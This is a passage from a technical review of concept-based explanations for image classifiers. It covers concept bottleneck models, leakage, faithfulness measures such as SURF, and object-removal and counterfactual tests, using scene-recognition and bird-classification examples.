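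Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons for a large residual. The concept list may lack the right words, or the network may use visual features that correspond to no human concept. The residual may also be large because the method uses few concepts and only positive weights. Without these restrictions, any 512 independent vectors could reproduce every class vector of a ResNet18 exactly, even if their names were meaningless, because the network has 512 features. A small residual is therefore impressive only if few concepts achieve it. For comparison, one could run the same greedy procedure on random vectors and measure how much of the class vector they account for.

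### Why only positive weights?

Zhou and colleagues excluded negative weights because they consider negated concepts harder to understand. "Bedroom, because of a bed" is easier to follow than "bedroom, because of a bed and no coffee table". The restriction also helps prevent a problem in ordinary regression, where a good fit can come from adding some concepts and subtracting nearly identical ones.

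The drawback is that evidence against a scene type is hidden in the residual. Suppose the class vector for "jail cell" is (3, −1, 2), so beds count for it and pillows count against it. The image with features (2, 1, 1) then has a "jail cell" score of 7.

| Weights allowed | Bed | Pillow | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Positive only | 6 | not used | 1 |

With positive weights only, the explanation no longer shows that pillows lower the score. The residual vector also grows longer, even though its contribution falls from 2 to 1. The contribution is smaller only because positive and negative parts of the residual cancel out in this photograph.

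A deeper difficulty is that the network's predictions don't determine the sign of a weight. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so subtracting the same vector from every class vector leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that vector is (4, 0, 0), "bedroom" changes from (3, 2, 2) to (−1, 2, 2). The method would then give "bed" no weight, although the altered network makes the same predictions.

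One remedy is to decompose the difference between two class vectors, such as "bedroom" minus "hotel room", which cancels any vector that both classes share. This would explain why the network preferred one label to the other, which is more useful to know. But negative weights would be hard to avoid, because anything that favours "hotel room" counts against "bedroom".

#### What the published lists show

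How much does the restriction change which concepts are chosen? In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues print lists from both kinds of method for 20 scene types. These are the ones for "bedroom":

| Method | Weights | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | positive only | headboard, pillow, eiderdown, shade, lower sash, shower, shirt |
| UFO | positive or negative | grandstand, coffee maker, doorframe, ladder, sculpture, spotlight, work surface, clock |

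The two lists share no concepts. Across all 20 scene types, the only shared concept is "television", for an outdoor parking garage. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the ban on negative weights, which surely plays a part, since a grandstand is much more likely to count against "bedroom" than for it.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition chooses concepts separately for each scene type, while UFO selects one small set for all of them. That is probably why "coffee maker" appears in 11 of UFO's 20 lists, including those for crosswalks and highways. UFO also removes correlated concepts beforehand and fits the network's outputs on ADE20k images instead of decomposing the class vector.

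Another result in the same paper suggests that these differences matter a lot. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used people's labels of which concepts were present instead of detector scores, and still allowed negative weights, the three leading concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (with a negative weight) and pillow. Allowing negative weights therefore doesn't necessarily push out the obvious concepts.

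Concept lists from Interpretable Basis Decomposition aren't stable either. In *UFO*, its concepts for "bathroom" are screen door, village, water tower, tray, candelabrum, stands and drinking glass. In the learnability study described earlier, its list for the same scene type included toilet, shower and bathtub, and the two lists shared only screen door. When one method's results vary this much between runs, a difference between two methods is weak evidence about any single setting.

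The comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *ELUDE* is somewhat fairer because both methods draw on the same 660 concepts. The two methods' lists shared 8 of 36 entries. But ELUDE uses presence labels rather than concept vectors. To isolate the effect of banning negative weights, one would run the greedy procedure twice on the same network, with the same concept vectors and the same number of concepts, and allow negative weights only the second time.

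## Building a classifier that predicts concepts first

The methods described so far explain an already trained network. The alternative is to build a classifier that must base its predictions on concepts. A concept bottleneck model gives a photograph a score for each concept on a list, then computes the scene type from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. This sum resembles a surrogate, but it makes the prediction itself rather than imitating another classifier. The model also has no residual, because information from the photograph can reach the scene scores only through the concept scores.

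### Concepts from human labels

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary network into a classifier that predicts concepts first. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and used human labels to train each unit to predict its concept. They tested this on knee X-rays with 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and on the CUB bird photographs with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The final step, which makes a prediction from the concepts, can learn from human concept labels or from the network's own concept scores, and this choice affects how often the classifier identifies the bird correctly.

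| Training | What the final step learns from | Correct species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | People's concept labels | 76.0% |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept predictor | 75.7% |
| Joint | Scores from a concept predictor that is still learning | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concept labels | 82.5% |

Joint training minimises the error on the species plus λ times the error on the concepts. With a small λ, the network can adjust its concept scores to help identify the species, even if the scores then match the concepts less well.

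The main advantage is that a person can correct a concept score and recompute the prediction. On the X-rays, which have severity grades from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten scores with the true values lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes some later models that also represent correlations between concepts, so correcting "bed" can also adjust "pillow". Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes only a number inside the model, not anything in the world. Setting the "bed" score to zero may therefore give a different result from painting the bed out of the image.

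Bottleneck models can also rely less on misleading backgrounds. The researchers pasted birds onto photographs from the Places collection, using a different type of place for each species, and reshuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%.

All this requires concept labels for training, which Places365 lacks.

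### Concepts without human labels

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labels with the output of two other models. The method starts from an existing network and has four steps.

1. For each scene type, the language model GPT-3 lists important features, things often seen nearby and broader categories.
2. A program deletes phrases that are too long, nearly repeat a scene type or another phrase, or match none of the training images well.
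3. CLIP, the network that matches images to phrases, scores every training image for every remaining phrase. A new layer learns weighted sums of the existing network's features that rise and fall with CLIP's scores. The program drops any phrase for which this fails.
4. A final layer learns to predict the true scene labels from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

Building the classifier takes at most 20 hours on one graphics processor, but nobody checks whether the concepts are in the pictures. One of the concepts in the Places365 model is "good acoustics", which a photograph can't show. Its score presumably reflects whatever CLIP associates with concert halls.

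Raters looked at the ten highest-scoring images for each concept in a similar model trained on ImageNet. They agreed that the concept's name fitted in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for automatically named units in the original network. As with single units, this test gives little evidence about the scores of ordinary photographs.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an object detector instead of CLIP to label the training images. The detector has to draw a box around each concept it reports, and concepts it never finds are dropped from the list.

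Benou and Riklin Raviv's method, SALF-CBM, gives each concept its own map. It still uses CLIP but directs it to one region at a time. A program makes 49 copies of every training image, each with a red circle in a different position, and CLIP scores each copy for every concept. A new layer then learns to produce a 7 × 7 map for each concept from the network's own feature maps, and the final layer predicts the label from one pooled score per map. A user can edit part of a map. When the model labelled a traffic light "parking meter", the researchers corrected the label by raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region.

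### Results on Places365

The table compares these models with the ResNet50 network they were built from. Accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the model ranks the correct scene type first.

| Final layer | Concepts available | Weights per scene type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unrestricted | none | all features | 48.56% |
| Ordinary, sparse | none | 25–35 features | 38.46% |
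| Label-free, sparse (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 2,202 | 25–35 concepts | 43.68% |
| Label-free, unrestricted | 2,202 | all concepts | 48.25% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse (Benou and Riklin Raviv) | 2,544 | probably 25–35 concepts | 46.73% |
| SALF-CBM, unrestricted | 2,544 | all concepts | 49.38% |

SALF-CBM with a sparse final layer is less than two percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted network. It is also much more accurate than a sparse layer on the network's unnamed features, so accurate prediction seems to require fewer concepts than unnamed features.

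But the ResNet50 learned its features from the object photographs in ImageNet. Its accuracy of 48.56% is well below the about 55% that networks trained on scenes reached in 2016. The table therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a network trained on scenes from the start would lose with a bottleneck.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* keeps CLIP as the classifier, and its method reproduces 79.92% of CLIP's predictions on Places365. This figure measures agreement with a network, so it can't be compared with the accuracies in the table. The explanations are also long, with an average of 490 concepts contributing noticeably to the score for an image on 100 ImageNet classes.

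### Counting the concepts a model uses

A list of 2,544 concepts sounds unmanageable, but most of them have no weight for any given scene type. Srivastava and colleagues therefore count the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

NEC = number of non-zero weights in the final layer / number of classes

If the label-free model has an NEC of 30, each scene type uses about 1.4% of the model's 2,202 concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) lists NEC values between 28 and 33 for four bottleneck models on Places365.

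NEC describes a class, but a single decision can involve more or fewer concepts. To see why a photograph was labelled "bedroom" rather than "hotel room", a person needs the concepts for both classes, which could total 60. However, a few of them may account for nearly all of the score. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) proposes measuring the average number of concepts needed to cover a chosen share of the contributions to a decision. If five concepts contribute 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the four largest contributions cover 95% of the total.

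#### Why compare at equal counts?

As with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a large enough set of concepts can reproduce a score even if the names are meaningless. Suppose that a network has two features and computes bedroom = 3a₁ + a₂. Someone mixes the features arbitrarily and names the results:

teapot = a₁ + a₂ and giraffe = a₁ − a₂

Then 2 × teapot + 1 × giraffe = 3a₁ + a₂, so this "explanation" reproduces the bedroom score exactly.

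Srivastava and colleagues prove the general case. The best weighted sum of k random mixtures of d features has an expected squared error at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and zero once k reaches d. A ResNet50 has 2,048 features and both bottleneck models in the table have more concepts than that, so without a limit on the number of weights, they could be about as accurate as the original network whatever the concepts were called. SALF-CBM's 49.38% is therefore not evidence that its concepts mean what their names suggest.

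*Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With about 57 concepts per class, a standard bottleneck model was right 91.2% of the time with chosen concepts and 89.2% with random ones. In a hierarchical model with about seven per class, the figures were 91.6% and 76.5%. The meaning of the concepts made a large difference only when there were few of them. (Small numbers can be enough for easy tasks. *AnyBottle* (2026) needs at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy on each of three small datasets.)

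On Places365, random concepts reach 17.6% accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average 28.6% over six NEC values from 5 to 30. The sparse label-free model's 43.68% accuracy is therefore probably due in part to what its concepts mean.

Random concepts can give high accuracy even at a low count. For birds, Srivastava and colleagues used a network already trained on the same species. At an NEC of 5, random concepts gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for label-free concepts and 75.8% for their own method. The network probably separates the species so well that almost any mixture of its features is informative. The same could happen with a network trained on Places365, so a fair comparison needs a random baseline at the same count and on the same network.

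### When a score contains more than its name

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information about something other than its concept. Suppose a model scores "bed" at about 0.95 in bedrooms and 0.80 in hotel rooms, although both always contain a bed. The final layer can then use the "bed" score to tell the two apart. The explanation will mention a bed, but the decision depends on whatever lowered the score, such as a desk or a suitcase. When a surrogate lacks the right concepts, there is a visible gap or residual, but the same gap can be hard to see in a bottleneck model because the concept scores carry the missing information.

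#### The bird test

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a jointly trained bottleneck model for classifying birds, which Koh and colleagues had released. As they had done for scenes, they fitted a surrogate to the model's predictions, using people's labels for 112 concepts. The surrogate reproduced only 29.4% of the predictions, slightly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18. They also compared the surrogate's ten most important concepts for each species with the ten most important in the model's own final layer. On average, the two sets shared two concepts, compared with about one for two random sets of ten.

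Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model depends on the exact values of its concept scores, which yes-or-no labels lack. They cite a loss of accuracy when Koh and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities. But probabilities are still continuous, and accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 77.6%.

The labels explain much of the low figure. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers to identify the true species from people's labels for each photograph, and the best was right only 37.5% of the time. These labels are noisy because only one worker labelled each photograph and many features are out of sight. Koh and colleagues avoided this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the collection are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, even in a photograph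 that shows only its head. The two sets of labels differ in about 18% of cases, so a model trained on one will match the other poorly.

The comparison with the ordinary network is fairer, but the 2.8-point gap is only about 32 test photographs, and the two classifiers differ in more than the bottleneck. The test gives little reason to think that this bottleneck model relies on visible concepts much more than an ordinary network does, but it also doesn't show that 70% of the model's behaviour has nothing to do with the concepts. The small overlap is also hard to interpret because correlated concepts can replace one another in a formula.

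#### Where the extra information comes from

Rounding each score to yes or no is an obvious remedy, but it made little difference in Saralajew and colleagues' tests on a jointly trained model when the training labels were the same for every bird of a species. A simple classifier identified 69.0% of the birds from the exact scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can be distinctive enough to identify the species.

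Limiting how much of the image each concept score can depend on had a much larger effect. When a ResNet50 computed the scores from the whole image, 72% of the birds could be identified from them. When each score could use only a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to the share that can be identified from people's labels. Training the patch-based model jointly on concepts and species raised the share to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

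Even with small patches, a concept's score did not always depend on the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the highest score was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict concepts about the rest of the bird. With labels for individual photographs, these figures were 59% and 46%.

SALF-CBM's maps may not show what a concept's score depends on. Each position in the last maps of a ResNet50 can draw on most of the photograph, so a "bed" map that is bright over the bed may still depend on the curtains. Blurring the bed and checking whether the "bed" score falls would be a better test.

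Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless, or even necessary when the concept list is incomplete. A "bed" score that also reflects the style of the room may well improve the scene classifier, but it makes a worse explanation. Someone who corrects the score after looking only at the bed may get an unexpected prediction.

### Rebuild the classifier or explain the one in use?

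Rebuilding a classifier makes the most sense when it is not yet in use and experts agree on the relevant concepts and can correct the concept scores. The X-ray task meets these conditions better than scene recognition does. Developers can also repair the final step directly. Oikarinen and colleagues changed ten weights in their ImageNet model, which corrected 38 predictions but made 17 correct ones wrong. The benefit depends on using the rebuilt model, and its concept scores still come from a network that nobody can interpret.

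To learn why an existing network made a particular decision, we must explain that network itself. A label-free model reuses the network's features, but its final layer learns from the true scene labels. If the original network classified an aquarium as a restaurant, the label-free model might classify it correctly, and its explanation would not help find the fault. The sparse label-free model and the unrestricted network disagree on at least 4.9% of test photographs, because their accuracies differ by that much. The real figure could be far higher, since two classifiers can make different mistakes.

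A developer could instead train the bottleneck's final layer on the existing network's predictions. This would produce another surrogate, but with machine-made concept scores in place of people's labels. Leakage could make it match the network well by using information that the concept names don't describe.

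## Checking the explanation against the classifier

An explanation can match a network's predictions for the wrong reasons, so researchers need to know what each kind of match is evidence for. Each of the three meanings of "because of the bed" needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The label "bed" predicts the output | Compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's on new photographs |
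| The network represents beds | Change the bed and see whether the network's "bed" score changes with it |
| Removing the bed would change the output | Remove the bed and run the network again |

### Agreement on the predicted class

The easiest test is to count how often the surrogate and the network predict the same scene type. The 95.7% for indoor and outdoor scenes and the 46.2% for 16 scene groups, both from *ELUDE*, are figures of this kind. They can hide large errors. Suppose that there are only four scene types, and that the network and its surrogate give these scores to one photograph:

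| Scene type | Network's score | Network's probability | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 4 | 66% | 4 | 70% |
| Hotel room | 3 | 24% | 0 | 1% |
| Youth hostel | 2 | 9% | 1 | 3% |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1% | 3 | 26% |

The network and the surrogate both predict "bedroom", so the photograph counts as a full match. But the network's closest alternative is "hotel room", while the surrogate's is "kitchen". A developer who relied on this surrogate to find near misses would investigate the wrong pair of scenes.

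A common scene type can also inflate the match. In the earlier example of 900 homes and 100 workplaces, a surrogate that always predicts "home" has a match of 90%. Averaged over the two scene types, its match is 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Agreement on all the class scores

Kumar and Ahuja propose a stricter test in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They call it SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness, and it compares all the outputs in two ways. Write y and p for the network's score and probability for a class, and ŷ and p̂ for the surrogate's. With sums over all N photographs and C classes,

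score error (SURF-MAE) = Σ |y − ŷ| / (N × C)

probability error (SURF-EMD) = Σ |p − p̂| / (2N)

The probability error is the share of probability the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. In the example above, the score error is (0 + 3 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.75 and the probability error is 0.28.

Kumar and Ahuja measure error in both scores and probabilities because each measure has a weakness. Scores have no fixed scale, so an error of 1.75 may be large for one network and small for another. The score error also gives every class the same weight, so with 365 scene types the predicted class hardly affects it. Probabilities are easier to compare, but softmax makes most of them tiny, so a surrogate can get a low probability error by reproducing little more than the top class.

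Adding 2 to all of a surrogate's scores can also raise the score error by 2, even though it leaves every probability unchanged. Centering both sets of scores before comparing them, by subtracting each set's own average for each photograph, would solve this.

#### What the surrogate may use

The result also depends on how the surrogate gets from the explanation to the class scores. Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements.

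1. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning that a reader must do to connect the explanation with the prediction.
2. It should use everything that the explanation shows the reader, including the importance of each concept.
3. The measure should cover all the classes.

SURF's surrogate is therefore a weighted sum with nothing to train. For each class,

ŷ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + b

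where c is a concept's score in the photograph, α is the concept's importance for the class and b is the network's own constant.

In the three-feature bedroom example, Interpretable Basis Decomposition reached the full score of 10 only by including 2 points from the residual. The residual is an unnamed vector that a reader can't use, so SURF would give the explanation a score of 8 and count the missing 2 points as an error.

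#### Explanations made worse on purpose

It is hard to test a measure of faithfulness because nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is. Kumar and Ahuja avoided this problem by constructing explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet50 trained to recognise 101 types of object.

The perfect explanation gives each class a single concept, which is the direction of the class vector, and uses the vector's length as the concept's importance. This reproduces the final layer exactly. A second explanation replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third also replaces the concept vectors with random ones. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect result and the random ones worse results.

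They compared SURF with two older measures, from the explanation methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. Both rebuild the feature vector from the concept scores, without using the concepts' importances, and run the network's final layer on it. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small extra network with about a million weights to do the rebuilding. The first three columns of figures give the share of photographs on which the surrogate and the network agree on the top class.

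| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF's surrogate | SURF's probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure cannot detect random importances because it does not use them. ConceptSHAP's measure scores the worst explanation highest, since a large enough trained network can learn to undo a random mixture of features. Its 9% score for the perfect explanation is probably due to a failure of training, because the same kind of network reached 97.6% from random concepts, but a measure that can fail in this way is still of little use.

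The middle row shows that top-class agreement can be high even with random importances. The surrogate's top class matched the network's 97.5% of the time, presumably because that class was usually far ahead of the rest. Some of the large probability error may come from scale, since importances below 1 can shrink all the scores and push the probabilities towards equality. But the order of the classes was also mostly lost, with a rank correlation of only 0.13 between the surrogate's scores and the network's, where 1 would mean the same order.

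#### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods, with five concepts per class. All seven discover their own concepts. CDISCO, ICE and CRAFT factorise the features, and ConceptSHAP searches for vectors that preserve accuracy. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions instead of one. The seventh method is a sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Same top class | Score error | Probability error |
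|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |

Five of the methods pick the same top class as the network more than 90% of the time, but even the best of them gives almost a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. CRAFT's probability error is about the same as the fully random explanation's.

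The best method can depend on the measure. Kumar and Ahuja found that ICE agreed with VGG11, an older network, on the top class for 93.7% of photographs, while the sparse autoencoder agreed for only 62.4%. But the autoencoder had a lower score error, 0.47 against 3.58 for ICE. For a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years.

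Kumar and Ahuja suggest two reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on other images. Most also don't require the concepts shown to the reader to account for the class scores. The comparison is a little harsh on methods designed to explain only the predicted class, but an explanation of why the network scored "bedroom" above "hotel room" has to get both scores right.

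#### Named concepts and scenes

These methods don't use a fixed concept list and were tested on objects and faces, so the figures are a poor guide to how well Broden concepts explain a Places365 network. Only some of the reasons these methods failed apply to Interpretable Basis Decomposition. It trains its "bed" detector on many kinds of image, so the detector should also work on kitchens. But its named concepts don't have to account for the whole score, and the mean residual is about two thirds, so its errors on SURF would probably be large.

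The measure is easy to adapt to a surrogate based on people's labels, where the concept scores are ones and zeros. The 37-concept bedroom formula would probably have a high score error, because its fit used only the predicted labels. Fitting a weighted sum directly to each class score would be a fairer test of what people's labels can reproduce.

Scene classifiers probably need this test more than the object classifier did. The object classifier was correct about 95.6% of the time, so it was probably confident about most photographs. A Places365 network is correct about 55% of the time, and several scenes are often plausible for the same photograph, so checking only whether the top classes agree can miss more.

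A good SURF result is only evidence that the concepts predict the outputs. The perfect explanation in the randomisation test has one concept for each class. For "bedroom", that concept would be the bedroom direction itself, from which a reader would learn nothing. SURF also can't distinguish a bed from a bedside lamp that always appears with it. Someone has to remove one and leave the other to do that.

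### Deletion tests and their faults

Many papers on discovered concepts delete the concepts in order of importance and treat a fast loss of accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. To delete a concept, ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero, and CDISCO sets some of the network's weights to zero.

Kumar and Ahuja consider these tests unreliable for two reasons. First, setting something to zero or grey may not remove the concept, and may affect other concepts. A grey rectangle in place of a bed can still have the outline of a bed, and it hides the pillows too. Second, the network was probably never trained on anything like the altered input, so its response may be unrelated to how it classifies ordinary photographs. Earlier research showed that someone can hide a model's reliance on an undesirable feature in real inputs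 by altering its behaviour on unrealistic ones.

These are good reasons to distrust grey rectangles, but not to give up on removal.

#### Does the concept score follow the concept?

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) used deletion to check concept scores instead of a classifier's decision, which is relevant to whether a system represents the concept at all. They took 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts: blood vessels, lesions and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of regions, and recorded how the concept scores changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly the blackout affected a concept and how much its score changed.

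For a language model that accepts images, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.71 for blood vessels on all four datasets, but only between 0.17 and 0.38 for the optic disc. One concept from a system can therefore be much more reliable than another, and a single average would hide this. But vessels run across most of the retina, so a score that fell as the picture got darker would also do well on them. The test is more informative for compact things, such as a lamp in a bedroom.

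Mollapour and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts each concept score from the blacked-out regions. It worked best for MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and explained 85% of the variation there. Yet MedSAM's faithfulness correlations were statistically significant in only three or four of 12 cases, depending on how the researchers weighted the images. The formula could predict a "bed" score just as well if that score depended entirely on the curtains.

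### Removing the bed from the photograph

More realistic edits reduce the problem of strange inputs. A fixed concept list helps because ADE20k already has outlines of the objects. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used such outlines to remove objects from the surroundings in ADE20k photographs. Each outline is widened slightly so that no edge of the object remains, and a network trained to fill gaps then paints in a plausible background. These removals significantly changed the predictions of both classification and segmentation models.

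It is easier to test whether the bed is necessary than whether it is enough. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compared the two kinds of edit on photographs of birds. When the program kept the bird and generated everything else, the backgrounds were unrealistic and had pieces of bird pasted into them. Removing the bird was much closer to what the program had been trained to do. Image models have improved greatly since then, but a test that keeps only the bed still requires them to generate an entire room, including any clues to what kind of room it is.

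#### Editing until the prediction changes

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) adds and replaces objects as well as removing them. For a photograph in one class, a program finds the photograph in another class with the most similar labelled objects. It then finds the edits that would turn the first photograph's list of objects into the second's with the least total change. An image model makes these edits one at a time until the classifier labels the photograph differently. The edited photograph is called a counterfactual image.

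After about 2.5 edits on average, a ResNet18 changed its prediction for 96% to 98% of everyday scenes from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Fewer edits mattered than earlier work suggested. For photographs that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled "bedroom", V-CECE found 12 relevant edits, compared with 121 for an earlier method that only compares lists of objects.

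A changed prediction doesn't by itself show which object was responsible. In a second experiment, classifiers judged from street photographs whether a car should stop or move. In one photograph, another car blocks the way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer to "move" as soon as that car was removed, and people agreed. DenseNet, a convolutional network, changed its answer only after six edits, which had also removed part of the pavement and a building and added a halo. Any of these changes could have caused the new answer.

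In the survey, DenseNet needed 5.2 edits on average, while people thought 2.2 should be enough. Only about 60% of its final images looked right to people, compared with 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper's text contradicts its table by giving 59.7% as the share of DenseNet images with faults.) Spanos and colleagues take this difference to suggest that convolutional networks don't use objects the way people do. That may be true, but the editing could also have left traces of the car that affected only DenseNet, and the survey was small. Removing a single object from the original photograph is a better way to learn what that object contributes.

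#### Checking the edit itself

Recent papers use several safeguards against unintended changes to the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) confines all changes to a region chosen beforehand, so nothing outside that region can explain a new prediction. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) lets the editing model change any part of the image, then checks the result. A program outlines the object, compares colours, edges and local structure before and after the edit, and accepts the edit only if enough has changed inside the outline and very little has changed outside it.

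An edit can pass this inspection and still mislead, because whatever replaces the bed may suggest a particular kind of room. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested for such effects by repeating all its object removals with a second, very different editing model. The main result stayed the same. Language models that accept images depend more than people do on how large and central an object is, and less on whether it is a person.

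Two other recent methods build the safeguard into the image generator, but neither is ready to use on an existing scene classifier. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) edits separate internal descriptions of each object and penalises unusual ones. It was tested on synthetic objects and faces. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues make the classifier part of the generator and guide the edits with a layer of named concepts, so the images explain that built-in classifier rather than a separate network.

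Comparing two generated pictures also limits the effect of editing faults. In one version of their method, Goyal and colleagues generate pictures with and without the concept, keeping all other settings the same, so the generator's flaws affect both. A similar control for a bedroom would replace the bed with another bed. If the "bedroom" score falls, the editing caused the drop. Painting over a piece of wall as large as the bed would show how much the size of the edit matters.

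#### Comparing the edit with the surrogate

Removing an object can also test a particular formula. With an invented intercept of −3, the 37-concept formula gave one photograph a 69% probability of "bedroom" with the bed and 3% without it. If someone paints out the bed and the network's own probability falls only to 50%, the formula greatly overstates the bed's importance in that photograph. Repeating this for many photographs and several concepts would show whether the weights predict how the network responds to real changes. This test is much harder to pass than agreement on unedited photographs, and a surrogate could fail it despite a good SURF result.

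### Editing the features instead

Researchers can check an explanation by changing the network's features instead of editing the image. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) does this with a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Its method finds directions without labels, then names them with Network Dissection. The network had labelled one photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence.

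| Change to the features | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | driveway | 69% |
| Remove the road | driveway | 30.5% |
| Replace the road with a building | apartment building | 22% |
| Remove the building | driveway | 70.4% |
| Replace the building with an aeroplane | runway | 57% |

For this photograph, the road matters to the prediction and the building hardly does. Removing an object is a different test from replacing it, since both replacements changed the predicted scene type and neither removal did.

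The direction of the change needs care. A vector that detects a concept well may be the wrong one for removing it. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the vector (1, −1) detects the signal s. But when the signal grows by 1, only x₁ changes, so the direction for adding or removing it is (1, 0). If z is the detector's output, Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate this direction as

cov(x, z) / var(z)

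which measures how much each feature tends to change when the detector's output rises by 1.

They showed the difference on a small network that identifies chess pieces. Half of the rooks in its training images had the word "rook" in the corner. When they put that word on every test image, the network called every piece a rook and was right only 34% of the time. Removing the word's estimated direction from the features raised accuracy to 65%, but subtracting the detector's vector did not help. This is a problem for TCAV, which measures sensitivity along a detector's vector.

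Edited features can also be unlike those of any real photograph, so Kumar and Ahuja's objection to unrealistic inputs applies here. If the "road" direction also responds to pavements, the edit removes both. The driveway experiment is good evidence that the network uses whatever the "road" direction detects, but testing whether the network would still predict "driveway" without the road requires an edited photograph.

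### What a report should state

To judge an explanation, a reader needs to know which checks it passed and what a useless explanation would have scored on them. For a bedroom surrogate, this information fits in a short table. All the figures here are invented except the best attainable match.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Test photographs | 3,900 from ADE20k, none of them from the fitting set |
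| What the surrogate uses | The 20 concepts shown to the reader, and no residual |
| Match on the predicted scene type | 60% overall, and 38% averaged over scene types |
| Comparison figures for the overall match | 10% for always predicting the commonest type, and a best attainable match of 75.7% |
| Probability error over all scene types | 0.35, compared with 0.80 for random concepts |
| Effect of removing the bed | The prediction changed in 45 of 100 bedroom photographs |
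| The surrogate's forecast for the same edits | A change in 80 of 100 |
| Controls | Replacing the bed with another bed changed 6 predictions, and painting over an equal area of wall changed 12 |
| Quality of the edits | 8 further photographs excluded because the bed was still visible, and 41 changes with a second editing model |

In this example, the bed clearly affects the network's predictions, but much less than the surrogate's weight for "bed" implies. Without the rows on removal, the report would show only that the labels predict the output fairly well, so it should avoid the word "because".

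## How many concepts people can follow

The checks in the previous section compare an explanation with a classifier but don't test whether people can follow the explanation. A surrogate with 64 concepts may match the network better than one with eight, but the closer match doesn't help a reader who gives up before finishing the list.

In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people cope with concept lists of different lengths and recommended using fewer than 32 concepts. Later papers cite 32 as an upper limit, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that longer lists take more time and few people want to read very long ones.

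### The 125-person study

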